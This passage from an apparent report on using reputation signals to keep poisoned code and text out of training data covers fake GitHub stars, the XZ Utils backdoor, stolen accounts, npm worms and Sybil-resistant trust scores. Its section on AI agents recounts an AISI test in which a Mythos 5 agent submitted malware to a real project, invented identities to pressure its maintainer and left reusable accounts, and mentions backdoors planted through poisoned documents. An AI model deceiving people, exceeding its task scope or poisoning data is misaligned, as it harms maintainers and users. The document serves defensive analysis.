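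Even malicious repositories can stay online for a long time. Kaspersky found GitVenom projects that had been online for about two years, despite containing code that stole passwords and cryptocurrency. The repository that gained its malware link after six months still had 175 of its 197 suspected fake stars more than a year later. Terefos describes another repository, created in 2021, that began to distribute malware only in June 2024, probably after a criminal took over the account. A six-month wait would have let all of these through, although the 2021 version of the last one was presumably harmless.

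The 90 percent figure also excludes the attackers who matter most here. StarScout can detect only campaigns with at least 50 suspected fake stars, so the data would not include a poisoner who bought 20 stars to pass a low threshold, and nobody knows how often such repositories disappear.

Even if poisoned repositories did disappear at the same rate, an attacker could publish more of them. If each had a 90 percent chance of disappearing, independently of the others, 22 repositories would give the attacker a 90 percent chance that at least one remained. Buying enough stars for all 22 to pass a five-star threshold would cost $53. Deletions are unlikely to be independent, because GitHub may link the accounts and remove everything at once. An attacker could reduce that risk by keeping the accounts separate, which takes more work but not much more money.

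## Contributor scores and the XZ Utils backdoor

Stars cost a few cents each, but nobody openly sells a long record of useful work on other people's projects, so a score based on such work should be harder to fake. Researchers have proposed two kinds of contributor score, one based on who works with whom and the other on how well a person follows good security practice.

### Mapping who works with whom

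*Trusting code in the wild*, the study of Rust developers mentioned earlier, scores developers by their position in a network. The researchers took the 1,000 most downloaded Rust packages and their dependencies, found GitHub repositories for 1,644 of them, and collected two years of changes, up to October 2022. They linked two developers if both had edited the same file within 30 days, or if one had reviewed the other's code. The network had 6,949 developers and 26,448 links. Nearly 98 percent of the developers were in a single connected group, in which two developers were on average 3.7 links apart.

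A centrality measure turns a person's position in such a network into a number. The study calculated five of them. Degree is the share of other developers to whom a person has a direct link, and betweenness is how often the person lies on the shortest route between two others. Eigenvector centrality and PageRank both give more credit for links to people who are central themselves. The most useful measure in the study was closeness, the inverse of a person's average distance from everyone else:

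$$C(v)=\frac{n-1}{\sum_{u\neq v} d(v,u)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of people in the connected group and $d(v,u)$ is the number of links on the shortest route from $v$ to $u$. Someone who averages three links from the others scores 1/3, and someone who averages five scores 1/5.

These measures show that people's work overlapped, not that they know or trust each other. When the researchers showed developers the names of people the network linked them to, the developers had never heard of the person in 41 percent of cases and said they had worked together directly in only 18 percent.

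### Whether developers trust central people

The researchers surveyed 285 developers in the network. Only 24 percent said they always or often review changes in other people's packages before using them. Fifty-one percent said the authors' and reviewers' reputations always or often affect how carefully they review, but only 29 percent said they always or often look at who those people are.

Each developer also said how carefully they would review code from ten named people. Of the 241 who answered in full, 148 gave the same answer for all ten. Among the other 93, closeness was the only measure with a statistically significant effect. They said they would review code less carefully if it came from people with higher closeness. The effect was weak. The centrality measures together explained 6 percent of the variation in the answers, and adding other differences between the named people raised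 this to 13 percent.

The researchers recommend that sites like GitHub give central contributors a badge. They argue that centrality is harder to manipulate than a follower count, because editing a shared file requires either permission to change the repository or an accepted pull request. This is an advantage over stars, but the study tested whether developers trust central contributors, not whether those contributors write safer code or are less likely to be attackers.

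Closeness is also easy to raise if every link counts equally. Suppose a well-connected developer is 2.7 links from everyone else on average. Anyone who edits a file alongside that developer is at most one link further from everyone else, so their average is at most 3.7, which is the average for the whole group. A newcomer could therefore get about an average closeness score from one accepted correction to a file that developer has edited.

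### How ARMS would score a contributor

ARMS, the scheme that Kalu and colleagues proposed in 2025 and revised in 2026, would look at the security of a person's past work. It uses seven signals:

| Signal | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Flaws in the person's code | How severe they were and how quickly the person fixed them |
| Vulnerable dependencies | How many of the person's projects use components with known flaws, and for how long |
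| Security scanning | Whether the person's projects use GitHub's scanners and respond to alerts |
| Integrity guarantees | Whether the projects sign their code |
| Branch protection | Whether the projects block unauthorised changes to the official copy |
| Security policy | Whether outsiders can report flaws privately |
| Automated workflows | Whether tests and security checks run automatically |

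The last five resemble checks in OpenSSF Scorecard. They describe repositories instead of people, so they count towards a person's score only if that person controls the settings.

The calculation has several steps. Each contribution $e$ gets a value $f_s(e)$ for each signal $s$. ARMS multiplies this value by a package usage factor $W_1(e)$, which is larger for widely used software. It then adds up the results for all of a person's contributions and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. The seven scores go into a weighted sum, which ARMS adjusts for the person's tenure $W_2$ and centrality $W_3$:

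$$R_1(a)=\left(\sum_{s=1}^{7}\alpha_s\,\mathrm{Score}_s(a)\right)\times \mathrm{Calibrate}\bigl(W_2(a),W_3(a)\bigr)$$

Tenure covers the age of the account, time spent on projects and amount of work done. Centrality covers a person's links to others and how long those links took to form. ARMS then compares the result with scores across the wider community.

ARMS is an untested proposal. Kalu and colleagues have not chosen the weights $\alpha_s$ or the calibration function, and they present each formula as one option among several. They plan to build a prototype and check whether the signals would have distinguished projects that later suffered attacks from similar projects that did not. They then plan to study how maintainers would use the scores.

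The proposal is also inconsistent about attackers. It lists people who fake security expertise among the threats ARMS should handle, but later acknowledges that using the signals means assuming good intentions and that they can't detect malicious ones.

### How an attacker came to run XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free set of programs for compressing files, and almost every Linux system includes it. For years a single volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. According to *Beneath the Mask* (Nealon, 2025), the attacker behind the backdoor used the name Jia Tan and a GitHub account, JiaT75, created in January 2021.

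The *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) dates Jia Tan's first contribution to 29 October 2021, when he emailed a harmless configuration file to the project's mailing list. More harmless changes followed, and Collin accepted the first of them in February 2022.

In April 2022, someone calling themselves Jigar Kumar began complaining on the mailing list that Collin was too slow to accept Jia Tan's work, and in June called for a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that XZ Utils was "an unpaid hobby project". Two weeks later another poster, Dennis Ens, suggested that he hand over part of the project. On 29 June Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already". Kumar and Ens were probably invented to put pressure on Collin, since many of the email addresses involved appear nowhere else on the internet.

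By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the official code directly, and in March 2023 they published their first release. Most of their work was unremarkable, and *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) found that it included more documentation and translation than program code. Jia Tan also reviewed other people's changes, answered users' questions and took over announcements. Only eight of their commits were malicious, out of 690 counted in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for* (Colomar, 2024). That total covers every branch of the project and may include some changes more than once.

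On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added the backdoor to the repository inside compressed files that looked like test data. The next day they published version 5.6.0. The downloadable release contained an altered script, absent from the repository, that extracted the hidden code when a Linux distributor built the software. The backdoor let the attacker run commands on a machine through SSH, the standard program for remote access, without logging in. Jia Tan pressed Fedora and Ubuntu to adopt the new versions, and another apparently invented person did the same with Debian.

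A Microsoft engineer, Andres Freund, found the backdoor by chance while investigating why SSH logins were using so much computing power. In his public warning of 29 March 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reported that a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. The backdoor had reached mostly test versions of Linux, and Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used it.

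### The same contributor at two dates

Kalu and colleagues conclude that ARMS would have given Jia Tan a low score on arrival in October 2021. The account was nine months old and had no earlier public work, and its first public pull request added a feature instead of fixing a problem. Many honest newcomers would get a low score for the same reasons.

They do not calculate a later score. The last column of the table below applies their description to mid-January 2024, just before the first malicious commit, which Przymus and Durieux date to 22 January.

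| Part of the score | October 2021 | Mid-January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Package usage | No public work to weigh | High, because almost every Linux system includes XZ Utils |
| Tenure | A nine-month-old account with no accepted work | A three-year-old account with 27 months in the project and hundreds of accepted commits |
| Centrality | Few links, all of them recent | A close link to Collin, and shared work with some of the 30 or more other people active in the project |
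| Flaws and dependencies | No evidence | Probably good, since the malicious commits came later |
| Repository settings | No evidence | Credit for any good settings, because Jia Tan helped run the project |

Jia Tan's score would almost certainly have risen a great deal. It might not have been among the highest, because XZ Utils has a small community and its links to other projects may be weak, but every part of the calculation would have moved in the attacker's favour. The package usage factor is particularly unhelpful because it gives extra credit for good work on widely used software, which is where an attacker most wants to be trusted.

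ARMS recommends that a project handle changes from people with high scores faster, under its normal rules. Faster handling would have made little difference by 2024, since Jia Tan no longer needed anyone's approval.

A score would have been more useful in June 2022, when Collin was deciding whether to share control. Jia Tan's account was then 17 months old and had only a few accepted changes, so its score would probably still have been low. *Trusting code in the wild* suggests that a reputation signal could have shown Collin whether Jia Tan and the people complaining were well regarded. But Collin already knew that Jia Tan was fairly new and had seen that the work was good. ARMS recommends safeguards such as two-person review when a contributor to such an important project has a low score, but Collin was looking for help because he didn't have a second person.

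### Looking for people who rise too fast

Nealon instead looked for contributors whose careers resembled Jia Tan's. The study compared XZ Utils with 19 similar projects and searched for people who had approved their own pull requests without review within two years of joining. It excluded anyone who had joined more than four years ago.

Out of 1,996 people who had submitted pull requests, the search found four. One was JiaT75, who had first done this after ten months. The other three were legitimate, including a new lead maintainer who had met the previous one in person. A second search looked for people who had written more than 5 percent of a project's commits but had been active for less than 20 percent of its history. It also found JiaT75, who had written 17.4 percent of the commits in 12.5 percent of the project's history, and three legitimate contributors, one of whom had appeared in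 the first search.

The first search wrongly flagged about 0.15 percent of the honest contributors, which is very low for a reputation signal. Jia Tan first approved their own pull request in December 2022, so a search the following month would have found the account more than a year before the backdoor. However, Nealon designed the searches after studying this attack and had no second attacker to test them on. An attacker who knew the rule could avoid being flagged by asking Collin to approve every change for two years.

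The false-positive rate would also be much higher in a training corpus. Nealon's projects were established and had many contributors. A young project with a single owner often has nobody else to approve a pull request, so the rule would flag every such owner who used pull requests.

Collecting the data is another obstacle. Nealon limited the study to 20 repositories because GitHub restricts automated queries and a large project can take several hours to download. The Rust researchers limited their network for the same reason. A builder with 224 million projects could score only a small fraction of the contributors unless GitHub calculated the scores itself.

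### Whether the cost protects anyone

Kalu and colleagues concede that any reputation system is "ineffective for insider threats where trust is deliberately built over time". They add that such attacks take the attacker substantial resources.

The XZ Utils attack cost far more than the $10 price of 100 stars. If Jia Tan took half of one programmer's time for 29 months, at a salary of $100,000 a year, the labour cost about $120,000, though the share of time and the salary are both guesses. Someone who had spent that much to control XZ Utils would have little reason to use it for poisoning a model, because the same control could give direct access to a large number of servers.

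The effort of building a reputation protects a training set only if the filter demands a record as good as Jia Tan's. Most programmers have never had hundreds of commits accepted into software that runs on nearly every Linux machine, so a filter that strict would remove almost all the code. If the threshold were low enough for most honest contributors to pass, an attacker could meet it with far less work, perhaps a few accepted corrections and a year's wait.

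Some of Jia Tan's work also took little effort, and documentation and translations attracted less scrutiny than code. Przymus and Durieux found signs of automatic tools, including a grammar checker and probably translation software. They recommend crediting changes made with such tools to the tool instead of the person, which would stop people building a reputation from them. This would require contributors to disclose that they used a tool, or someone else to detect it.

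GitHub now uses a simple reputation rule to control the volume of submissions, not for security. Chiang (2026) explains in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* that maintainers can limit how many pull requests an outsider may have open at once. Since October 2026 they have been able to exempt accounts above a chosen age, or with a chosen number of accepted pull requests in that project. Jia Tan could have met almost any such requirement by 2024. Chiang argues that these limits reduce the poor work maintainers receive but don't solve the problem of trust, because most serious attacks come through people or accounts that projects already trust.

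### Stolen accounts

An attacker can avoid the years of work by taking over the account of someone who has already done it. In July 2018, an attacker took over the account of a maintainer of ESLint, a popular tool for finding mistakes in JavaScript. According to ESLint's *Postmortem for Malicious Packages Published on July 12th, 2018* (2018), the maintainer had reused a password on several sites and had not turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The attacker presumably found the password in data stolen from another site.

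The attacker published malicious versions of two packages on npm, the JavaScript registry. When a programmer installed one, it stole the programmer's credentials for publishing packages. A user reported the second package after 37 minutes, and npm removed it less than two hours after it appeared. The malicious code went offline shortly before 12:30 UTC that day, and npm cancelled every access token issued before 12:30 in case the attacker had stolen any.

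No score could have predicted this account theft, because the maintainer's reputation was real and there had been no suspicious activity on the account beforehand. Kalu and colleagues therefore leave stolen accounts out of ARMS, and *Trusting code in the wild* lists them as a limitation of centrality.

The Shai-Hulud worm, which first appeared in September 2025, automated this kind of theft. IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026) describes how it spreads, based on investigations by the security company Sygnia. Attackers take over the account of a widely used package's maintainer, often through a deceptive message, and publish malware through the maintainer's normal release process. Anyone who installs the release runs the malware, which searches their computer for passwords and keys. If it finds credentials for publishing other packages, it infects those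 packages too.

One stolen account can therefore lead to hundreds more. The worm infects accounts regardless of their reputation, and it spreads faster through popular packages.

Later versions have continued to appear. In August 2026, a variant called ChainDrop infected more than 400 npm packages with a combined two billion monthly installations, according to *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026). TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gives a much higher count and reports that the attackers took over GitHub accounts connected to popular libraries. In September, researchers found a known version of Shai-Hulud's malware in four new npm releases, as Woollacott (2026) reported in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*. *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) describes such attacks as ordinary by October.

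### Packages and repositories

Most of these attacks would have put little or no malicious text into a training set. The attackers wanted people to install malware, so they placed it in packages, the finished releases that programmers download. Datasets like The Stack v3 instead copy repositories, which can differ from packages because whoever publishes a release can add files that are not in the repository.

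| Attack | In the released package | In the repository |
|---|---|---|
| ESLint, 2018 | Malicious install script | ESLint reports none |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | Altered script that activated the backdoor | Hidden code in files labelled as test data |
| ChainDrop, 2026 | Malware that spreads to other packages | No trace, according to Antipov (2026), in *Червь Shai-Hulud добрался до npm* |

A crawler that visited the XZ Utils repository in March 2024 would have found the test files, but a source-code pipeline would normally discard them because they are not readable text. Collin explains in his statement on the *xz backdoor* that the files are harmless without the script, which was never in the repository.

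Malicious packages can still reach a training set indirectly. Programmers sometimes copy the packages they use into their own repositories, where a crawler would treat them as ordinary source files and give them the reputation of the project that copied them.

More importantly, the attackers could have changed the repositories too. Jia Tan had permission to do so, and Shai-Hulud searches for GitHub credentials as well as npm ones. In the March 2026 attacks on Python projects, the attackers did put malware into other people's repositories. *Re-Enabled GitHub Actions Expose Thousands of Repositories to Mini Shai-Hulud* (Zanki, 2026) describes another route through GitHub Actions, which are reusable scripts that projects run automatically, for example to test their code. In September 2026, two hijacked Actions were re-enabled with the malicious versions still in place, which exposed thousands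 of repositories that used them. This doesn't show that the attackers changed any source code in those repositories, but a script with write permission could.

Hundreds of files of gibberish would stand out in a small trusted project like XZ Utils. An attacker who wanted to poison a model would be much less obvious adding a few misleading statements to the documentation, where Jia Tan did much of their work. The ordinary-looking documents that Hu and colleagues used to plant a backdoor in an agent would also fit better there than in program code. But their successful attacks used far more text than one such project could hold, so the attacker would need many trusted projects.

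A worm could provide those projects, but probably not for long. Suppose it poisons 444 repositories and each owner removes the poison after two hours, about as long as the second ESLint package was available. If a crawler visits each repository once, at a random time over three months, it has about a one in 1,100 chance of copying the poisoned version of each, and would collect 0.4 poisoned repositories on average. If the poison stayed for a week, the crawler would collect about 34.

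Poison could easily last that long. The ESLint attack caused an error that a user noticed, and security companies can look for malware that steals passwords. A changed sentence in a manual causes no error and contains no malware for them to find. The real owner might still notice an unfamiliar commit, especially in a project with few changes, and would have good reason to remove it.

Stolen reputation is easier to defend against than earned reputation in one respect, because the account's honest owner is there to repair the damage. A builder who waits six months and then checks for corrections has a reasonable chance of catching the poison. The builder would have to compare the original copy with the later version and drop files whose changes the owner had reversed, since checking only whether the repository still exists would miss these repairs. Waiting is less likely to help when the attacker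 is the maintainer, as in XZ Utils, because the person responsible for finding the poison is the one who put it there.

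## AI agents that build or invent a reputation

Jia Tan worked on XZ Utils for more than two years before planting the backdoor, and most attackers can't put in that much labour. AI agents can now do much of this work, including finding small bugs, writing and submitting fixes, and answering reviewers' questions. If useful contributions take little effort to produce, a long list of them no longer shows that anyone put in much work.

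### Twenty-two projects in two weeks

On 1 February 2026, someone opened a GitHub account in the name of Kai Gritun. Within two weeks the account had sent 103 pull requests to 95 repositories, and 22 projects had accepted code from it. Nx, a widely used development tool, and Cloudflare's toolkit for programmers were among the projects that had accepted or were considering its changes.

Kai Gritun was an AI agent. Its profile didn't mention this, and it became known only because the agent emailed a developer to offer its services. Nobody found a malicious change among its contributions, and whoever ran it may have been looking for customers.

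Even so, by mid-February the account would have passed a filter that required 20 accepted changes to other people's projects, and accepted changes are among the hardest signals to fake. A minimum account age would have excluded the account only until it was old enough.

GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* is based on interviews with the team behind OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant. The project displayed badges showing how many of a person's pull requests it had merged, and its maintainers treated a high number as a sign of trust. To raise their own count, some people began copying other contributors' pull requests instead of having their agents write fixes. Some contributors had several hundred pull requests open at once.

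Honest people also produce code at this speed. *575 Pull Requests in Three Weeks* (2026) is a maintainer's account of using an AI system to repair 20 old Perl repositories. The maintainer reviewed and merged about 27 changes a day and fixed memory leaks and security holes that had been there for years. A filter that rejected contributors for working this fast would also reject this maintainer.

### Two engineers who did not exist

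An agent can also invent people to vouch for it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI models could carry out cyberattacks on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran the test 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

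In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, created false identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

Reuters (2026) identified the project as myNetwork, a program for scanning networks, and the person who had raised the alarm as Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student. Demir had been turned down for more than 20 internships and wanted to improve his profile by helping with projects. He posted a warning that the pull request contained malware. The account that had submitted it insisted that the code was harmless, and a second account, supposedly belonging to an engineer in Germany, agreed. Demir said the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone", but he checked the code again with Anthropic's Claude chatbot and stood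 by his warning.

Anyone who only counted opinions would have sided with the agent. The people who pressed Lasse Collin to share control of XZ Utils were probably invented too, but in that case a person presumably had to write the messages.

Reputation signals could have helped against the false accounts. AISI dates all the unsanctioned activity to 25–28 July, so the accounts were probably no more than four days old. A reputation score might also have counted against Demir, who was only starting to build a record, but the attack failed because people examined the code.

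The agent also left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents in the test found and used them. Accounts passed from one agent to another can keep aging, so account age would be a weaker signal against a longer campaign.

AISI tested the agents under unusual conditions. It gave them open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, and the agents had no instructions to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going beyond its intended scope. AISI cautions that it saw only a few events and can't say how likely they would be elsewhere.

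It also isn't clear whether the agent understood that its targets were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. For judging reputation signals, the agent's beliefs matter less than its ability to produce the accounts and arguments. A human attacker could direct an agent to do the same.

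In another case, an agent used a real person's existing account, so a rule against new accounts would not have helped. In May 2026, a developer of Fedora, a version of Linux, noticed that a contributor's account was reassigning bug reports and posting unhelpful replies. *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* reports that the agent persuaded maintainers to merge questionable code into Fedora's installer, and that several other projects accepted some of its pull requests. The contributor said that someone had stolen the account's credentials.

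### Pull requests that maintainers call slop

Maintainers now use the term "AI slop" for low-quality contributions generated with little effort. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular, well-established GitHub repositories for pull requests with "slop" or a similar term in the title or a label. After removing false matches by hand, they were left with 1,786 pull requests by 1,074 authors. The earliest dated from July 2024, and the monthly count had reached 335 by July 2026.

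Only 76 of the 10,000 repositories had any, and two of those accounted for 42 percent of the total. The researchers treat their numbers as a minimum because many maintainers refuse such work without labelling it.

Maintainers closed nearly all of these pull requests, half of them within about six and a half hours, and merged only 11. In a study of pull requests from before AI coding tools, projects merged about 85 percent. The two rates are not directly comparable, because maintainers mostly use the label for work they have decided to refuse. The sample would miss contributions like Kai Gritun's, which maintainers accepted without knowing that an agent had written them.

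The typical flagged pull request had a single commit and changed two files, the same as in the older study.

The study doesn't show whether account age or past work distinguishes the authors of slop from other contributors. The researchers recorded who the authors were, but did not compare their histories with those of people whose work the same projects accepted. They did record maintainers' reasons:

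| Reason | Given by maintainers | Given by bots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 439 | 0 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | 0 |
| Changes made no sense | 122 | 0 |
| Looked AI-generated, with no other reason | 117 | 54 |
| Author's profile | 82 | 12 |
| Might be malicious | 3 | 0 |

All 12 decisions that bots based on a contributor's profile came from one project, Hugging Face's Transformers library. Its bot listed new accounts and an unusual number of forks within 24 hours among the common reasons for flagging someone. The summary of the paper says a large majority of pull requests were closed over AI policies or the author's profile, but the paper's counts for those two reasons add up to 13 percent at most.

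Some maintainers use reputation to refuse contributions, but nobody has measured how often they are right to do so. Three cases involved suspected malice, but maintainers were mostly rejecting work that wasted their time, and a poisoner's contribution could be useful enough to avoid that complaint.

### The cost to honest newcomers

As maintainers become more suspicious, honest newcomers find it harder to get a first contribution accepted. Raskin and colleagues cite Afroz and colleagues, who analysed 294 repositories and found that pull requests increased in 2025 while the share that projects merged fell. That share fell further for one-time contributors than for others.

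Maintainers probably turn away some beginners who wrote the code themselves. Raskin and colleagues acknowledge that maintainers may confuse inexperienced people's poor work with AI-generated work. Only 4 percent of the contributors protested, which suggests that such mistakes are uncommon, though a discouraged beginner might leave without protesting.

Newcomers who use AI can still make useful contributions. According to OpenClaw's maintainers, a good proportion of the first-time pull requests they merged came from people who weren't developers. These people had a specific problem, used an agent to write a change, and worked with the maintainers to finish it. The maintainers now give more weight to evidence about the change itself, such as screenshots of tests or a transcript of the contributor's conversation with the agent. This is fairer to newcomers because it doesn't depend on their past,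 but it offers little protection against poisoning, since an attacker whose code works can provide genuine screenshots.

A dataset builder who counted only accepted pull requests would exclude all the refused ones, but the count would also favour contributors who submit a lot. Fewer than one in four of the projects that Kai Gritun approached accepted anything. At that rate, a student who sends one careful fix will probably have nothing accepted, while an agent that sends a hundred will have more than 20 accepted. A minimum of five accepted changes would exclude most students and admit the agent.

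### Why extra accounts raise some scores

Computer scientists have studied the problem of invented identities for more than 20 years. Douceur (2002) named the Sybil attack in *The Sybil Attack*, a paper on how a network can tell whether two accounts belong to different people. If no central authority checks identities, the network can test new accounts directly or rely on accounts it has already accepted.

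A direct test of whether accounts belong to different people is to give them all a resource-intensive task, such as a hard calculation, at the same time. An attacker with $\rho$ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can then pass as about $\rho$ people. If the tests take place at different times, the attacker can pass them one after another, and there is no limit on the number of people they can pass as.

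The alternative is to admit anyone that $q$ accepted accounts vouch for. This fails once an attacker controls $q$ accepted accounts, because those accounts can vouch for any number of others.

GitHub is a central authority, but it doesn't check that each account belongs to a different person. Useful contributions have served as an informal version of the resource-intensive task, since one programmer could do only a limited amount of work. AI agents greatly increase $\rho$, and contributors don't all have to do the work at the same time.

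Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms*, studied scores calculated from a graph whose points are accounts and whose weighted links represent trust. They called a score symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links, so renaming the accounts would not change it. The centrality measures in the study of Rust developers are all symmetric.

No useful symmetric score can withstand a Sybil attack. An attacker can create one fake account for every real one and link the fakes in exactly the same pattern, without any real person having to trust them. Because a symmetric score depends only on the pattern of links, the fake twin of the most trusted developer gets the same score as the real one.

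The solution is to treat some accounts differently from the start. A builder could choose a few trusted people or projects, called seeds, and measure how much trust reaches each account from them. Suppose a builder acts as the only seed and gives 8 units of trust to developer A and 5 to developer B. A gives 4 units to C, and B gives 2 units to C. B also gives 1 unit to X, the attacker, for one small fix that B accepted. X then opens 100 fake accounts, and each of the attacker's 101 accounts gives 10 units to each of the others.

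The table compares two scores. The first adds up all the trust an account receives, whoever it comes from. The second is the maximum flow, which is the most trust that can travel from the seed to the account without any link carrying more than its weight.

| Account | Trust received, before the fakes | Trust received, after | Flow from the seed, before | Flow from the seed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
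| A | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| X | 1 | 1,001 | 1 | 1 |
| Each fake | – | 1,000 | – | 1 |

The fake accounts take X from last place to first on the simple sum, but they do nothing for X's flow score. Any trust that reaches the attacker's accounts has to cross the one link from B to X, which carries 1 unit. In general, if $w_{ij}$ is the trust that account $i$ gives account $j$, the flow score of any account $v$ that belongs to the attacker is limited by

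$$R(v)\;\le\sum_{i\ \text{honest},\;\, j\ \text{attacker's}} w_{ij}.$$

A poisoner could still use this gap in the protection to place many files in the training data. Each fake also has a flow score of 1, so a filter with a threshold of 1 would admit all 101 accounts. The builder can close the gap by counting each unit of trust only once. The 101 accounts would then share a single unit, and if the builder took ten files per unit, the accounts could contribute ten files in total.

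Seeds are therefore effective against invented people, such as the supposed German engineer, because no real person trusts them. They are less effective against an agent that does useful work. If the 22 projects that accepted Kai Gritun's code were well connected to the seeds and each gave the account 1 unit, it would have 22 units, nearly three times as many as A. At ten files per unit, it could contribute 220 files, close to the 250 documents required for the simplest pretraining attack. These numbers are only illustrative, but the limit depends on how hard it is to earn real people's trust, and agents are making that easier.

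Newcomers do badly here too. An honest student whom nobody in the network knows gets a flow of zero, which is less than X. A whole community of programmers, such as one working in an obscure language, also gets zero if none of the seeds has a link to it.

### Vouching for people

A merged pull request is weak evidence of trust, because the maintainer approved a change and may know nothing about the person who submitted it. In February 2026, the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch, a tool for stating trust explicitly. Willison (2026), in *Vouch*, explains that people can't contribute to a project until someone it trusts has vouched for them, and that the project can block bad contributors by "denouncing" them. Each project sets its own standard for vouching.

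Vouch can automatically close pull requests from people nobody has vouched for. It would have closed the malicious pull request in the AISI incident if a project as small as myNetwork had used it. It would also close a stranger's first honest fix, so newcomers have to persuade somebody to vouch for them before they show any code. There seems to be no published study of how well Vouch keeps out attackers or how many newcomers it discourages.

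A dataset builder could easily read Vouch's records because each project keeps its list in a plain text file. According to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*, projects can combine their lists so that someone trusted in one is trusted in others. The combined lists would form the kind of graph that Cheng and Friedman studied, and the graph's safety would depend on how the scores are calculated.

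In *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files*, the developer rosslazer describes a program that collects every Vouch list on GitHub and scores each person, giving more weight to vouches from repositories with many stars. The next step would be to approve contributors automatically. But an attacker can inflate these scores by creating a repository, vouching for any number of accounts in it, and buying 100 stars for $10. A builder would do better to start from a few chosen projects and follow the vouches outward.

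Even then, a vouch only allows someone to submit work, which a maintainer will still review. It doesn't cover the code in that person's own repositories, which perhaps nobody has reviewed. An attacker could behave well in one project to get a vouch and publish the poisoned code elsewhere. Also, only projects that use the tool have vouches, and these must be a tiny fraction of the 224 million in The Stack v3.

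Denouncements are less useful. A builder could easily exclude code from denounced accounts, but an attacker can open a new account, and anyone with a repository can denounce a rival. Most people on these lists are probably there because they annoyed a maintainer, which has little to do with poisoning.

If a builder uses vouches at all, they would work best as a way to set how many files to take from a person's repositories, because using them to decide whether to take any files would discard almost everything.

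### Limiting pull requests

GitHub lets maintainers limit how many pull requests an outsider may have open, without relying on anyone to vouch for that person. GitHub (2026) introduced these limits for single repositories in June. Since August, maintainers have also been able to set one limit for all of an organisation's repositories (GitHub, *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

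The limits help against people who flood one project. They would have done almost nothing about Kai Gritun, who sent 103 pull requests to 95 repositories. Even a limit of one open pull request per person in every repository could have delayed at most eight of them. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* acknowledges this weakness and says the company is exploring controls that work across repositories.

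The slop study suggests that the limits would often miss ordinary slop too, because most people who submitted it had only one flagged pull request. In Click, one of the two worst-affected projects, 256 people submitted 291 flagged pull requests. A limit of one open pull request per person could have held back at most 35 of these, ignoring any other pull requests those people had open. In Transformers, it could have held back at most 156 of 454. Maintainers also close most slop within hours, which frees the submitter to open more.

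A dataset builder learns nothing about contributors from these limits, only that the project gets too many pull requests. The limits might still help slightly and indirectly, if maintainers with fewer submissions to read review each one more carefully and catch more poisoned submissions.

Instead of excluding unknown accounts, a dataset builder could take a few files from each, which would keep some of the newcomers' code. But an agent could get around this limit by running many accounts and giving each its own small, working project. The limit would hold better if it applied to all unknown accounts together. If the builder kept a random 1 percent of all the files these accounts had published, an attacker would have to publish about 100 times as many poisoned files to get the same number into the dataset, but 99 percent of newcomers' files would also be left out.

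## Trusted websites that carry strangers' text

GitHub records who submitted each change, so a dataset builder can try to rate the contributors. Most pretraining text comes from ordinary websites, which rarely keep such records. Builders who want to rate the reputation of web text therefore usually rate the domain (the registered name, such as wikipedia.org) or the host (a single site, such as en.wikipedia.org).

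### From Reddit votes to link rankings

OpenAI used an early reputation filter to build WebText, the training set for its GPT-2 model. According to *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, the researchers collected only pages linked to in posts on Reddit, a discussion site, that had at least three "karma", a score based on users' votes. They took the votes as a sign that people had found a page interesting, educational "or just funny". This gave them 45 million links and, after cleaning, slightly more than eight million documents.

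Faking three votes is about as easy as faking five stars. People also voted on the page as they saw it, and its owner could have changed it before OpenAI copied it.

For GPT-3, OpenAI filtered Common Crawl with a classifier trained on WebText, Wikipedia and books, as Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues recount in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024). This turned a reputation signal into a content filter, so a page with no votes could pass if it resembled pages that had received them.

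Recent open datasets use domain reputation mainly to exclude sites already identified as bad. FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token dataset, uses a blocklist to remove adult content, and Dolma 3 also uses blocklists. A blocklist lets in every site that isn't on it, so an attacker's new website would pass. When several pages are near-duplicates, FineWeb keeps one at random, whereas The Stack v3 keeps the file with the most stars.

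Links between sites could provide a more positive signal. Common Crawl uses them to help decide which hosts to visit and how many pages to copy from each. Its measure, harmonic centrality, resembles the closeness score in the study of Rust developers:

$$H(v)=\sum_{u\neq v}\frac{1}{d(u,v)}$$

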